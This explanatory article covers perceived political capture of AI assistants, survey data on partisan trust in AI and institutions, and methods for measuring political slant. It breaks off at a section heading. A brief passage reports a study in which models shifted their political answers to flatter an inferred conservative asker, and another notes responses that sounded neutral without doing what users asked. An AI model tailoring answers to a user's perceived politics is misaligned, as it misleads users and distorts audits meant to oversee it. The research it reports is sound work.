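# Perceived political capture of AI assistants and its cost to trust in institutions

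## What perceived capture means, and whose legitimacy is at stake

People increasingly ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about politics and morals. Perceived capture is the belief, true or not, that an assistant's answers serve a political camp, a company or a government rather than its users. It matters most on contested questions, where informed people disagree because their values differ, or where a large group rejects the expert consensus. Most of the evidence is American, so the camps in it are usually Republicans and Democrats, but groups that fit neither party can also suspect capture.

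In July 2025 a user of the social network X asked Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI, to identify the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for what he called an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. A day later he released a changed Grok, which answered the same question with "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning too few births to keep a population from shrinking. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study of seven chatbots by the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the episode.

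Someone who worries about falsehoods online could find the first answer sensible, even obvious. Someone who thinks that platforms use the word "misinformation" as a pretext for removing conservative opinions would recognise the other side's vocabulary in it. In the second answer, the reader who distrusts platforms sees a plain demographic problem, while the reader worried about falsehoods sees the owner's opinion, with the owner's apology as evidence. Both also learned that one man could replace an answer overnight.

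### Where an answer's lean comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and it picks up outlooks that are common there. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, which Musk and others accuse of leaning the same way. Developers then train the model further on sample answers that contractors write and on people's ratings of the model's answers, so that it produces more of the kind raters prefer. If most raters share a view of what a reasonable answer looks like, the model will tend to reproduce it.

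Some evidence suggests that this later training adds to the lean. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, compared "base" models, which have been through only the first stage, with the conversational models that the public uses. On a combined score from four methods, the base models leaned mildly left and the conversational ones leaned further left. Rozado cautions that base models often produce incoherent text, which could hide part of whatever lean they have.

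Developers also write behaviour documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that describe how they want their models to act. These documents shape an assistant's default behaviour, which is how it answers when neither the user nor the operator (the business deploying it) has given other instructions. Operators can add standing instructions that users normally do not see, so a newspaper and a church could build assistants on the same model and get different answers to the same question about abortion.

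Many assistants search the web before they answer, so the sources they retrieve matter too, though perhaps less than a reader would guess from the links. Truth Search, the assistant of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on the answer engine Perplexity. When Brookings tested it, it cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, but still scored left of centre on both political quizzes the researchers used. Arya, from the conservative network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question, which the researchers attribute to fine-tuning, the further training described above. People could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Truth Search's politics depending on whether they judged it by its links or its text.

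An assistant's answer doesn't show what shaped it. The same sentence could come from many forum posts, a rater's taste, a published rule or an executive's order, so users have to guess, and perceived capture is one of the guesses they make.

### How it differs from bias and from regulatory capture

Two other terms describe the answer itself. Perceived slant is the political lean that human readers report seeing in it. Measured slant is the lean that a test, a text comparison or another model assigns to it. Neither gives the answer's "true" bias, because people disagree about what counts as neutral, and neither shows whom the answer serves. A reader can notice a lean and attribute it to the training text without suspecting anyone. Another reader can find nothing wrong with the wording of a bland answer or a refusal and still believe that the company is protecting its relations with the government.

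Americans on both the right and the left suspect political capture of AI assistants, but their suspicions go beyond what has been measured. Conservatives complain that mainstream assistants lean left, and Rozado's scores support them. But the scores don't show whether anyone chose that lean to serve someone's interests. Liberals point to technology executives' courtship of the Trump administration, such as Mark Zuckerberg's apology for "too much censorship" at Meta and the gold-based plaque that Apple's Tim Cook gave the president. That conduct is documented, but its effect on assistants' answers is hard to find. Brookings compared the models of autumn 2025 with Rozado's earlier results and found a clear move to the right only in Grok, and only on one of two quizzes. The other quiz classified Grok as an "establishment liberal".

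Economists use "regulatory capture" to mean that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to police, which an investigator can check against the agency's decisions. Perceived capture is a belief that users hold, so researchers find it by asking them. The two can overlap, for example when users think that an AI company has bought its regulator. But users can also believe that a developer with a clean record is captured, or fail to notice that a developer really does take orders.

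### Trust and legitimacy

Trust is willingness to rely on an answer or on an institution, and survey designers have to specify which they mean. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a body has the right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. A user may trust an assistant completely with a tax form but deny that its developer has the right to decide how it talks about gender.

The psychologist Tom Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes legitimacy as a property that leads people to believe an authority is appropriate, proper and just, so that they feel obliged to defer to it and do so voluntarily. The sociologist Mark Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the audience's self-interest, from moral legitimacy, which rests on approval, and cognitive legitimacy, which an organisation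 has when people understand it and take it for granted. An AI company can have pragmatic legitimacy but little moral legitimacy. Its usage figures would then look healthy even though many of its users thought it had no right to its influence.

Political scientists also distinguish support for what an authority does from support for the authority itself. David Easton called the first "specific" support, which follows the performance of the people in charge, and the second "diffuse" support, a reserve of goodwill that carries an institution through unpopular decisions. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), written soon after Watergate, Easton asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents. He thought this shift, though small in wording, could be traumatic for a political system. The corresponding shift for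 an AI user is from "this answer was slanted" to "these companies rig their answers". Surveys do not separate the two kinds of support well. Easton cites work by Jack Citrin and David Elkins, who found that people's answers about political trust depend heavily on what they think of whoever is in office.

In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) propose two reasons people accept an authority they did not choose. One is trustworthiness, which covers the leaders' motives and their administration's competence and results. The other is procedural justice, which people perceive when the authority follows neutral, open and consistent rules and treats people with respect. Using interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries, they found considerable evidence that both were associated with willingness to obey the police, the courts and the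 tax department. They also suggest that unfair procedure may outweigh a good record on everything else. If so, accurate answers would not be enough for an AI assistant if users thought the rules behind them were arbitrary, and an overnight correction by the owner falls far short of a neutral, open procedure.

The comparison is limited because a survey taken at one time cannot show whether fairness produces deference or the reverse, and because an assistant, unlike a tax department, cannot compel people. But Levi and colleagues also argue that a group with permanent minority status may lose its sense of ownership and come to see policy as biased, and this seems to apply well to assistants. A group that had no say in an assistant's defaults, and expects never to have one, is in a similar position whatever its politics.

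### Who can lose standing

The developer's legitimacy is most obviously at stake, since it chose the training, the raters and the rules, followed by that of public bodies. A city or health service that offers residents an assistant also takes on any suspicion of it. A regulator can lose trust whether or not it acts, because people who see a slant will blame it for doing nothing, and people who saw none will take an order to change the answers as proof that the government now controls them. Brookings holds that both complaints have merit, and warns that pressure on companies to please the administration would damage trust just as a left lean does.

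Perceived capture can also damage the legitimacy of the institutions whose consensus an assistant repeats, chiefly science, medicine and the press. These institutions have the least control over how the assistant is perceived. When a technology company's assistant tells a sceptical parent that childhood vaccines are safe, it repeats the conclusion of medical researchers. If the parent decides that the assistant is partisan, the researchers may look partisan too, although they had no part in the exchange.

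### Who already distrusts institutions

Trust in these bodies is already low and divided by party. The polling firm Gallup asks Americans each year how much confidence they have in a list of institutions. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports an average of 27% for June 2026 across the 14 institutions Gallup has followed since 1993. Republicans were on average 13 points more confident than Democrats, a record gap. In October, *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows for trust in the federal government and in each of its three branches.

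The averages don't show which party distrusts which institutions, so the table uses party breakdowns from three surveys. Gallup (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 1,001 adults in June. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) gives the party figures from Gallup's September poll about the news media. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* uses a survey from October 2025.

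| Institution or group | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Source and answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 65% | with the party they lean to | 90% | Pew Research Center: "great deal" or "fair amount" |
| Mass media | 22% | 31% | 50% | Fischer: "great deal" or "fair amount" |
| Higher education | 23% | 39% | 50% | Gallup: "great deal" or "quite a lot" |
| Newspapers | 10% | 17% | 23% | Gallup: "great deal" or "quite a lot" |
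| Medical system | 30% | 29% | 26% | Gallup: "great deal" or "quite a lot" |
| Large technology companies | 29% | 19% | 13% | Gallup: "great deal" or "quite a lot" |

Comparisons are more reliable along a row than down a column, because the questions differ between rows. On Gallup's scale, 28% of Americans have high confidence in "the medical system", while 79% have at least a fair amount in "medical scientists" in the detailed results of Pew Research Center (2026). The different wording surely explains part of that gap. The party samples are also small, so a four-point gap between parties, like the one on the medical system, may not reflect a real difference.

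The table suggests that Republicans and Democrats have different reasons to distrust an assistant's answer. Republicans have less confidence in the scientists, universities and newspapers whose views it repeats, while Democrats have less confidence in the kind of company that makes it. Confidence in large technology companies has fallen from 32% in 2020 to 20%, the lowest yet, and 56% of adults under 35 have very little confidence in them.

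Some of this distrust depends on which party is in power. Republican trust in the media rose from 8% to 22% in a single year, which *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) identifies as the main reason for a small overall recovery. Gallup concludes that confidence now varies with who holds office. In Easton's terms, much of it is specific support. Republican confidence in scientists, by contrast, fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, and the gap between the parties has stayed about the same since, through a change of president. That looks more like a loss of diffuse support, though people have lost enthusiasm more than they have rejected scientists outright. *The surprising truth about trust in science* cites a long-running American survey in which more than 80% of people have had at least some confidence in the scientific community for fifty years, while the share with a great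 deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022.

Confidence in institutions differs by race as well as by party. In Gallup's June tables, 51% of white adults and 35% of non-white adults have high confidence in the police, while 34% of white adults and 46% of non-white adults have high confidence in higher education. Before the pandemic, Black Americans had less confidence in scientists than white Americans did. Pew Research Center found that this gap has largely closed because white Republicans lost confidence while Black Americans' confidence stayed the same.

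Such distrust can have historical causes. For forty years the US Public Health Service left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis in order to study the disease. A person who knows this has a reason, independent of party politics, to doubt official medicine. In *Rebuilding trust between police & communities through procedural justice & reconciliation*, O'Brien and Tyler (2020) treat such a legacy as a separate problem that calls for reconciliation as well as fair treatment from now on.

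The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* reports surveys from May 2025 to March 2026 in which trust in political institutions differed by geography and personal economic security as well as by party. Religion is harder to document because Gallup's tables don't break results down by it. But a believer whose church rejects evolution has reason to distrust what an assistant says about biology, and knowing their party wouldn't reveal that.

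### From an answer to a loss of trust

The case for worrying about perceived capture rests on a causal chain. An assistant answers a contested question, and a reader perceives a slant, concludes that it serves someone, and comes to distrust the assistant. The reader may then leave for an assistant that seems friendlier, or may stay and think less of the institutions the answer relied on.

Rozado warns that if most assistants lean the same way, the public could divide into people who treat AI output as authoritative and people who see it as a tool of manipulation. Rozado also warns that if assistants come to differ, people may pick the one that confirms what they already believe. Both warnings are forecasts, because Rozado measured what models write and did not study how readers respond.

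Any of these steps may fail to follow from the one before. Plenty of people read a newspaper whose politics they dislike because the sports pages are good, and a user may likewise keep a slanted assistant because it writes good code. A user who distrusts the assistant may also go on trusting the doctors, if they decide that the company has misrepresented what the doctors say.

Distrust of an institution could also come before the perception that an assistant is captured. Someone who gave up on the press years ago may see a slant in any answer that cites a newspaper, and stop using the assistant. In a survey, that person looks just like someone who lost trust in the press because of the assistant. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to measure trust in the institution first, randomly assign people to see different answers, and then measure trust again.

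## How trust in AI differs by political group

In US polls, whether Republicans or Democrats trust AI more depends on what pollsters ask about. Only about one in ten people in either party trust what chatbots tell them about politics. Democrats now clearly have less trust than Republicans in AI companies and in the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2024, the two parties had similar views of the companies, and Republicans had more doubts about the regulators.

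### Trust in the answers

The most direct comparison comes from an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports that 37% of respondents trusted political information from traditional media "most of the time" or "just about always", compared with 20% for social media and 12% for AI chatbots. More than half "almost never" trusted political information from chatbots.

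About one in ten Democrats trusted chatbots for political information, and the share was similar among Republicans and independents. By contrast, more than half of Democrats but about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media. Trust in chatbots differed more by age than by party, with 17% of adults under 30 trusting them for political information, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over.

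The lack of a party gap is not necessarily good news for developers, because a gap has little room to appear when so few people in any group trust a source. Many respondents may also not have formed a view, since only about a fifth had got any political information from a chatbot in the previous week. Shin writes that partisan divides "have not yet fully extended" to the newer sources, which leaves open the possibility that they will.

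Equal shares of Republicans and Democrats may also distrust chatbots for different reasons. A Republican might say he almost never trusts them because he thinks they lean left, while a Democrat might say the same because she thinks their makers are currying favour with the president. Someone else might give that answer after catching a chatbot inventing a quotation.

A June 2026 survey of 2,585 voters found a similar pattern. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that 57% trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. It also reports that 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents who lean to neither party trust AI "a great deal". That label is probably a mistake, because if about 36% of voters trusted AI a great deal and 57% had little or no trust, only about 7% would be left for every answer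 in between. The figures make more sense if they combine the two positive answers.

Read that way, the poll matches Shin's results, with little trust among most people and only a small difference between the parties. The five-point gap between the 915 Republicans and 1,013 Democrats is about the smallest that could be distinguished from chance in groups of that size. The gap between Republicans and independents is twice as large.

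The question also combined accuracy and bias, which a study of perceived capture needs to measure separately. Voters who think AI is neutral but makes mistakes and voters who think it gets the facts right but slants them would both have to say they don't trust it to be "accurate and unbiased".

People are less suspicious of AI when the subject isn't politics. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked how much people trusted 15 sources for information about the government. Chatbots came last, with 7% trusting them a great deal or quite a bit and 71% trusting them a little or not at all. When the same people rated their confidence that information from AI in general is "reliable and factual", 49% had little or none, down from 64% in 2024. Confidence in AI information has grown even though more Americans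 now expect AI to hurt society than did a year earlier. AP-NORC's published results don't break down any of these AI questions by party.

### Trust in the companies and the regulators

Pew Research Center asked American adults two questions about AI in August 2024 and again in February 2026, when 5,119 people took part. One was how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and the other was how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The table shows the share who answered "not too much" or "none", from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

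| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | More distrustful party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% | Republicans, by 16 points |
| Government to regulate AI | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% | Democrats, by 13 points |
| Companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% | Republicans, by 1 point |
| Companies to develop AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% | Democrats, by 12 points |

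Over eighteen months, distrust on regulation rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 points among Republicans. Republicans had been more distrustful by 16 points, but by the end Democrats were more distrustful by 13. Among all adults, distrust rose by only 5 points. On companies, the opposing shifts among Democrats and Republicans cancelled out, so the national figure was 59% both times.

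These gaps are too large to be sampling error, since each party's 2026 figure has a margin of error of just over two points. Republicans have become less distrustful, but most still lack confidence in both the government and the companies. Only 8% of all adults have a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the companies.

Ratings of individual companies have moved in the same direction. The Axios Harris Poll 100 annually ranks the reputations of 100 well-known companies in the United States. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. By comparison, *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (The Harris Poll, 2026) puts the average gap for the ten best-rated companies at 2.3 points. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which ranked 15th overall while OpenAI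 ranked 68th, had a gap of only 1 point.

Anthropic entered the ranking only in 2026, so there is no earlier score to show whether its dispute with the Trump administration affected its result. The administration wanted the company to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Democrats may have come to see the company more favorably because the president disliked it.

News reports have overstated what these scores show. The Washington Times (2026) described the OpenAI gap in percentage points and wrote that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. According to Axios, people rate three companies on seven aspects of reputation, of which trust is only one, and a formula turns the ratings into a score. The scores are therefore not percentages of people, and they aren't evidence of near-universal dislike. Each company's score is based on about 325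 people, which leaves rather few in each party. A 12-point gap is probably real even so, but a 1-point gap could easily be zero or several points. The Harris Poll also changed its formula in 2026. It says the change moved companies' scores by 0.1 points on average, which doesn't rule out a larger effect on the gaps between parties.

People rate only companies they know, which also complicates comparisons between parties. Researchers at Caltech found no major party differences in awareness of the largest technology companies, such as Google and Amazon, but significant ones for some AI companies. Men were also more likely than women to have heard of each AI company in the study, by 8.5 percentage points for OpenAI and about 12 for Anthropic. The Democrats who rate Anthropic may therefore differ from other Democrats, and the makeup of that group may change as the company becomes better known.

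### Why the parties changed places

The change of president is the most likely explanation for the reversal on regulation. Pew conducted its first survey under Joe Biden and its second under Donald Trump. In the summers of 2024 and 2026, AP-NORC asked a much broader question about trust in federal agencies as a source of information about the government. The share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. (A summary slide describes these people as having "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, but the detailed chart shows that most had only a moderate amount.) Although this question was not about AI, the parties crossed over in the same way and by nearly twice as much.

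Early in Trump's second term, Republicans overtook Democrats in trusting the United States to regulate AI well. In a 2025 Pew poll cited by The Washington Times, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the country to do so. Pew worded its 2024 question differently, so the size of the change is uncertain, though its direction is clear.

Opinion that shifts this quickly with the presidency looks like what Easton calls specific support, which depends on the people in charge. But most people in each party lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI even when their own party held the White House. Under a Democratic president in 2024, 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence, as did 61% of Republicans under a Republican president in 2026. This may be a more lasting kind of distrust, or simply doubt that any government can keep up with the technology.

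AI policy also changed with the president. The new administration favoured deregulation and ordered federal agencies to buy politically neutral models, so some Democrats may have been judging its AI decisions rather than the president. Two surveys eighteen months apart can't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer should be careful about offering government approval as proof that its assistant is fair, because 70% of Republicans doubted the government in 2024 and 74% of Democrats doubted it in 2026.

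The change of president explains the shift in opinion about companies less directly, because voters don't elect company executives. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured Republicans. It also points to concern about jobs, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. John Gerzema, the chief executive of The Harris Poll, describes a division between people who see AI as a "benefactor" and those who see a "broligarchy", meaning rule by a clique of technology executives.

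Only the last of these concerns comes close to perceived capture. A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI because of layoffs may have no opinion about whose interests ChatGPT's answers serve. The share of Democrats who lack confidence in AI companies (65%) therefore doesn't measure how many think the companies' assistants favor the other side.

### Use is not trust

In one survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in AI companies, but about equally likely to use chatbots (50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans). This suggests that distrust of AI companies doesn't keep people away from their products.

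Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, analysed 34,749 responses from 17,369 American workers in a Gallup panel in 2024 and 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI in their jobs at least a few times a week. A reader could take this gap as a sign that Republicans are wary of the technology.

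Bloom and Makridis tested that reading by comparing people who were alike in other ways. Over the whole period, Democrats were 4.8 points more likely than Republicans to be frequent users. But 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans, and graduates use AI more whatever their politics. Adjusting for education reduced the gap to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. With further adjustments for occupation, industry and personal characteristics such as age and sex, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to be frequent users.

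These survey results are good evidence against the idea that Republicans are boycotting AI at work, but they don't show that Republicans trust it. Employers often choose the tools, and a worker can use one every day without trusting what it writes about immigration. The survey also defined AI as a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person normally performs, which covers much more than assistants. The results are also of limited use for understanding people outside the parties, because Bloom and Makridis assigned independents to the party they had most recently named and dropped those who had only ever called themselves independent, which removed about a third of the original responses.

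*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that this share has risen since 2025, but that 57% of those who get news this way at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate.

Sometimes people use an assistant because they have few alternatives. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults about AI and health in February and March. Among those who had used AI for health advice in the past year, 19% said the cost of seeing a doctor or other provider was a major reason. The share was 32% among those with household incomes under $40,000. People who struggle to afford a doctor may use a chatbot without trusting it much, because it answers immediately and doesn't charge for a visit.

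Still, users trust AI far more than non-users do. In the same poll, 69% of those who had used it for advice about their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Good experiences may have built that trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to try it, and a single poll can't show which. But the 51-point gap is far larger than any party gap these surveys found on AI, so a poll with more users in one party than in the other could show a party difference in trust that mostly reflects who uses AI.

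Even estimates of how many people use AI for politics depend on the question asked. In Shin's survey, about a fifth of Americans had got political information from a chatbot in the past week. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, based on 1,000 adults in March 2026, found that about 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which implies that about 44% use them at least sometimes. But Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and elections, reports a poll in which 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter.

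The number of people who did something last week can't exceed the number who have ever done it, so these questions must measure different things. Shin's survey suggests an explanation. Only 33% of the people who had got political information from a chatbot named finding it among their purposes, and the rest may have come across it during other tasks. Since about a fifth of adults had got such information, that 33% is about 7% of all adults, which is close to the 9%. Many people apparently see political content in AI answers without thinking they asked for it, and they may not think to mention it when a pollster asks about trust in AI and politics.

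### Groups that party labels miss

Race, religion and a long-standing distrust of experts can also give people reasons to be suspicious of an assistant, but there is much less evidence about these factors.

Pollsters have mostly measured how AI use and general outlook on AI differ by race. Gottfried and colleagues found that 70% of Asian adults use chatbots, compared with 49% of Black adults, 49% of Hispanic adults and 46% of white adults. Asian adults were also the only group in which more people expected AI to affect them positively than negatively. White adults were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with 43% expecting it to be negative, compared with 35% of Black adults, though more Black and Hispanic adults were unsure. The published results don't break down answers about confidence in government and companies by race.

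Other surveys suggest that Black and Hispanic Americans are relatively willing to bring sensitive questions to AI. In KFF's survey from early 2026, 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 12% of white adults. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to do so. These groups may trust assistants more than they trust official institutions, but difficulty in getting care could also explain part of the pattern, since uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to have used AI for mental health advice. Nobody has published the figures that would settle the question, such as how much Black Americans who distrust official medicine trust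 a chatbot's medical answers.

Pew, KFF, AP-NORC, the Weidenbaum Center and The Center Square publish no results on trust in AI by religious group, but KFF has already collected some of the data needed to start. In May 2026 it asked 2,480 adults how often they used AI for health information and whether they could tell true from false in the answers. The questionnaire, which KFF (2026) published with the overall results, also covered religion and support for two political movements, Trump's Make America Great Again and Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), the health movement associated with Robert F. Kennedy Jr. About 28% of the sample were born-again or evangelical Christians and 41% supported MAHA, so both groups were large enough to analyse. KFF (2026) broke down the responses about AI by age, race, education and income, but not by religion or support for either movement.

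The most important group for perceived capture is people who already reject the institutions whose conclusions assistants repeat. No published survey seems to measure trust in AI within this group. The closest result, from KFF's polling dashboard, is that adults who frequently use AI tools or social media for health information are more likely to believe several false claims about vaccines. This casts doubt on the assumption that people who doubt the medical consensus will avoid mainstream assistants.

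Age could explain the link between believing the false claims and using AI for health information, because adults aged 30 to 49 are more likely than older adults to do both. People without a health care provider they trust are also more likely to believe the claims, and some of them may turn to AI because they have no one else to ask. The link therefore doesn't show that assistants spread the claims or that doubters trust assistants.

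Pew's data on why people avoid chatbots also can't show whether political slant is a factor, because it wasn't among the five reasons the survey offered non-users. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of non-users, privacy for 54% and doubts about accuracy for 45%. The other two options were not knowing how to use a chatbot and fear of being judged. Anyone who avoids chatbots because of political slant would have had to choose another reason, most likely accuracy.

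There appear to be no published figures on trust in AI answers among supporters of populist parties outside the United States, such as Alternative for Germany or Reform UK. Figures for American Republicans would be a poor substitute. Republicans became more confident in AI regulation when their own party took office, and supporters of a party in opposition have had no such reason to change their minds. Most of these supporters would also be judging foreign companies' assistants, which gives them a reason for suspicion that Americans of either party lack.

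### A checklist for reading polls on trust in AI

- What did people have to trust? A headline about "trust in AI" could refer to chatbots' answers, to the companies or to the regulators, and the party pattern differs between them. For answers, the subject matters as well, because someone may trust a chatbot about a rash but not about the government.
- What was the exact wording, and which replies did the pollster count as trust? In Pew's 2025 poll 44% of Americans had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI well. In February 2026 only 25% had at least some confidence in "the U.S. government" to do so effectively. Opinion may have changed a little in between, but the wording probably accounts for much of the difference.
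- Where did the independents go? Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. In KFF's May sample this practice raises the Republican share from 26% to 37% and still leaves a quarter of adults who lean neither way. Those people often disappear from the results, or form a group so small that its figures are unreliable.
- Does the percentage refer to users or to everyone? Haner's 57% describes people who get news from chatbots, who are a minority of Americans. A figure for users will usually make AI look more trusted than a figure for the whole public.
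- When did the interviews take place? Pew published its February 2026 results in June, and The Harris Poll gathered its company ratings more than two months before it released them. On regulation, a figure from 2024 now names the wrong party as the more distrustful one.

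## How to measure whether people see an assistant's answers as slanted

Polls find that people from different parties trust chatbots' political answers about equally, but polls can't show what people notice when they read an answer. To learn that, researchers have to start with the answers themselves, and they have used four main methods. They give the model a political questionnaire, compare its words or positions with those of politicians, have another model grade its answers, or ask people from different parties to rate them. Only the last method captures perceived slant. The other three produce measured slant, which is much cheaper to collect but can differ from what readers see.

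### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give the model a multiple-choice test that people take online, such as the Political Compass Test, and convert its answers into a position on an economic and a social scale. Rozado gave each model three of these tests ten times and averaged the results, which put the conversational models left of centre on both scales. A computer can run these tests, so they suit frequent monitoring. Maxim Lott quizzes chatbots every day and publishes their answers on the website Tracking AI.

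The score can depend heavily on how the researcher asks. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes an early finding of liberal bias that came from the order of the questions. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for the average Democrat's and the average Republican's positions in a fixed order. When a critic reversed that order, ChatGPT's "opinions" mostly matched the Republican's. The score can also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) moved six left-leaning models right of centre on Pew's survey questions by presenting the asker as a conservative Republican.

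Few users ask an assistant to choose from a set of answers, so a questionnaire may also reveal little about how it handles ordinary requests. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found that models' questionnaire positions did not significantly predict their errors in detecting political bias in texts.

### Comparison with politicians and voters

Rozado also compared models' vocabulary with that of the US Congress. The comparison used 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats say much more often than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "illegal immigrants" and "religious freedom". Rozado then had the models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and counted the phrases. The score relies on Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a number that is zero when two sets of frequencies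 are identical and rises as they differ:

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means that the model's phrases are closer to the Democrats', and every conversational model had one. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated strongly (0.80) with AllSides' left-to-right political ratings of the outlets.

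That is good support for using the method on newspapers, but an assistant arguing against stricter gun laws may still write "gun violence" several times. Rozado also suggests the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English. RightwingGPT, an experimental model trained on right-leaning text, used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones.

Comparing positions avoids the problem of vocabulary. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 31 models vote on 495 bills from Congress, decide 59 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a large survey of voters. On the main party dimension, the models fell between the Democrats and Republicans in Congress. Compared with voters, however, even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak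 Democrat.

Aldahoul and colleagues also found that a model with an overall score close to the centre could still express strong views on individual topics. It could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Readers from both parties could therefore find plenty to object to.

Whether an assistant seems slanted also depends on the reader's country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that compared about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 Swedish political issues with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT mostly wrote neutral texts. Grok was the exception, particularly on migration, crime and gender. ChatGPT may therefore seem left-wing to an American and moderate to a Swede even if it gives both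 much the same opinions.

### Grading by another model

Rozado had a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, label the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Left-leaning was the most common label for every conversational model. It also scored how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures, and figures on the left scored higher.

AI companies now use AI models to grade their own assistants for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* presents an automated evaluation meant to resemble real use. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests, each with one request from a left-leaning perspective and one from a right-leaning perspective, and a grader checked whether the model treated them equally well. The company acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*,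 2025). eWeek's *Anthropic* reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's grader ranked two competitors above Claude, so it didn't obviously favour its maker. But graders can disagree about what counts as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted responses that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

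Model graders agree with people only moderately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.626 between the average score from three grader models and the average from three human readers, so the models' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human scores. The researchers chose the 100 responses for their difficulty, which may have lowered the agreement. But the readers were volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, and the wider public might agree with the graders even less.

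The political economist Andrew Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) that the public is unlikely to trust companies' bias ratings of their own products, even if the ratings are good. Hall discloses paid advisory work for Meta, which also develops AI models, so outside researchers may not be fully independent either.

### Ratings by people of different parties

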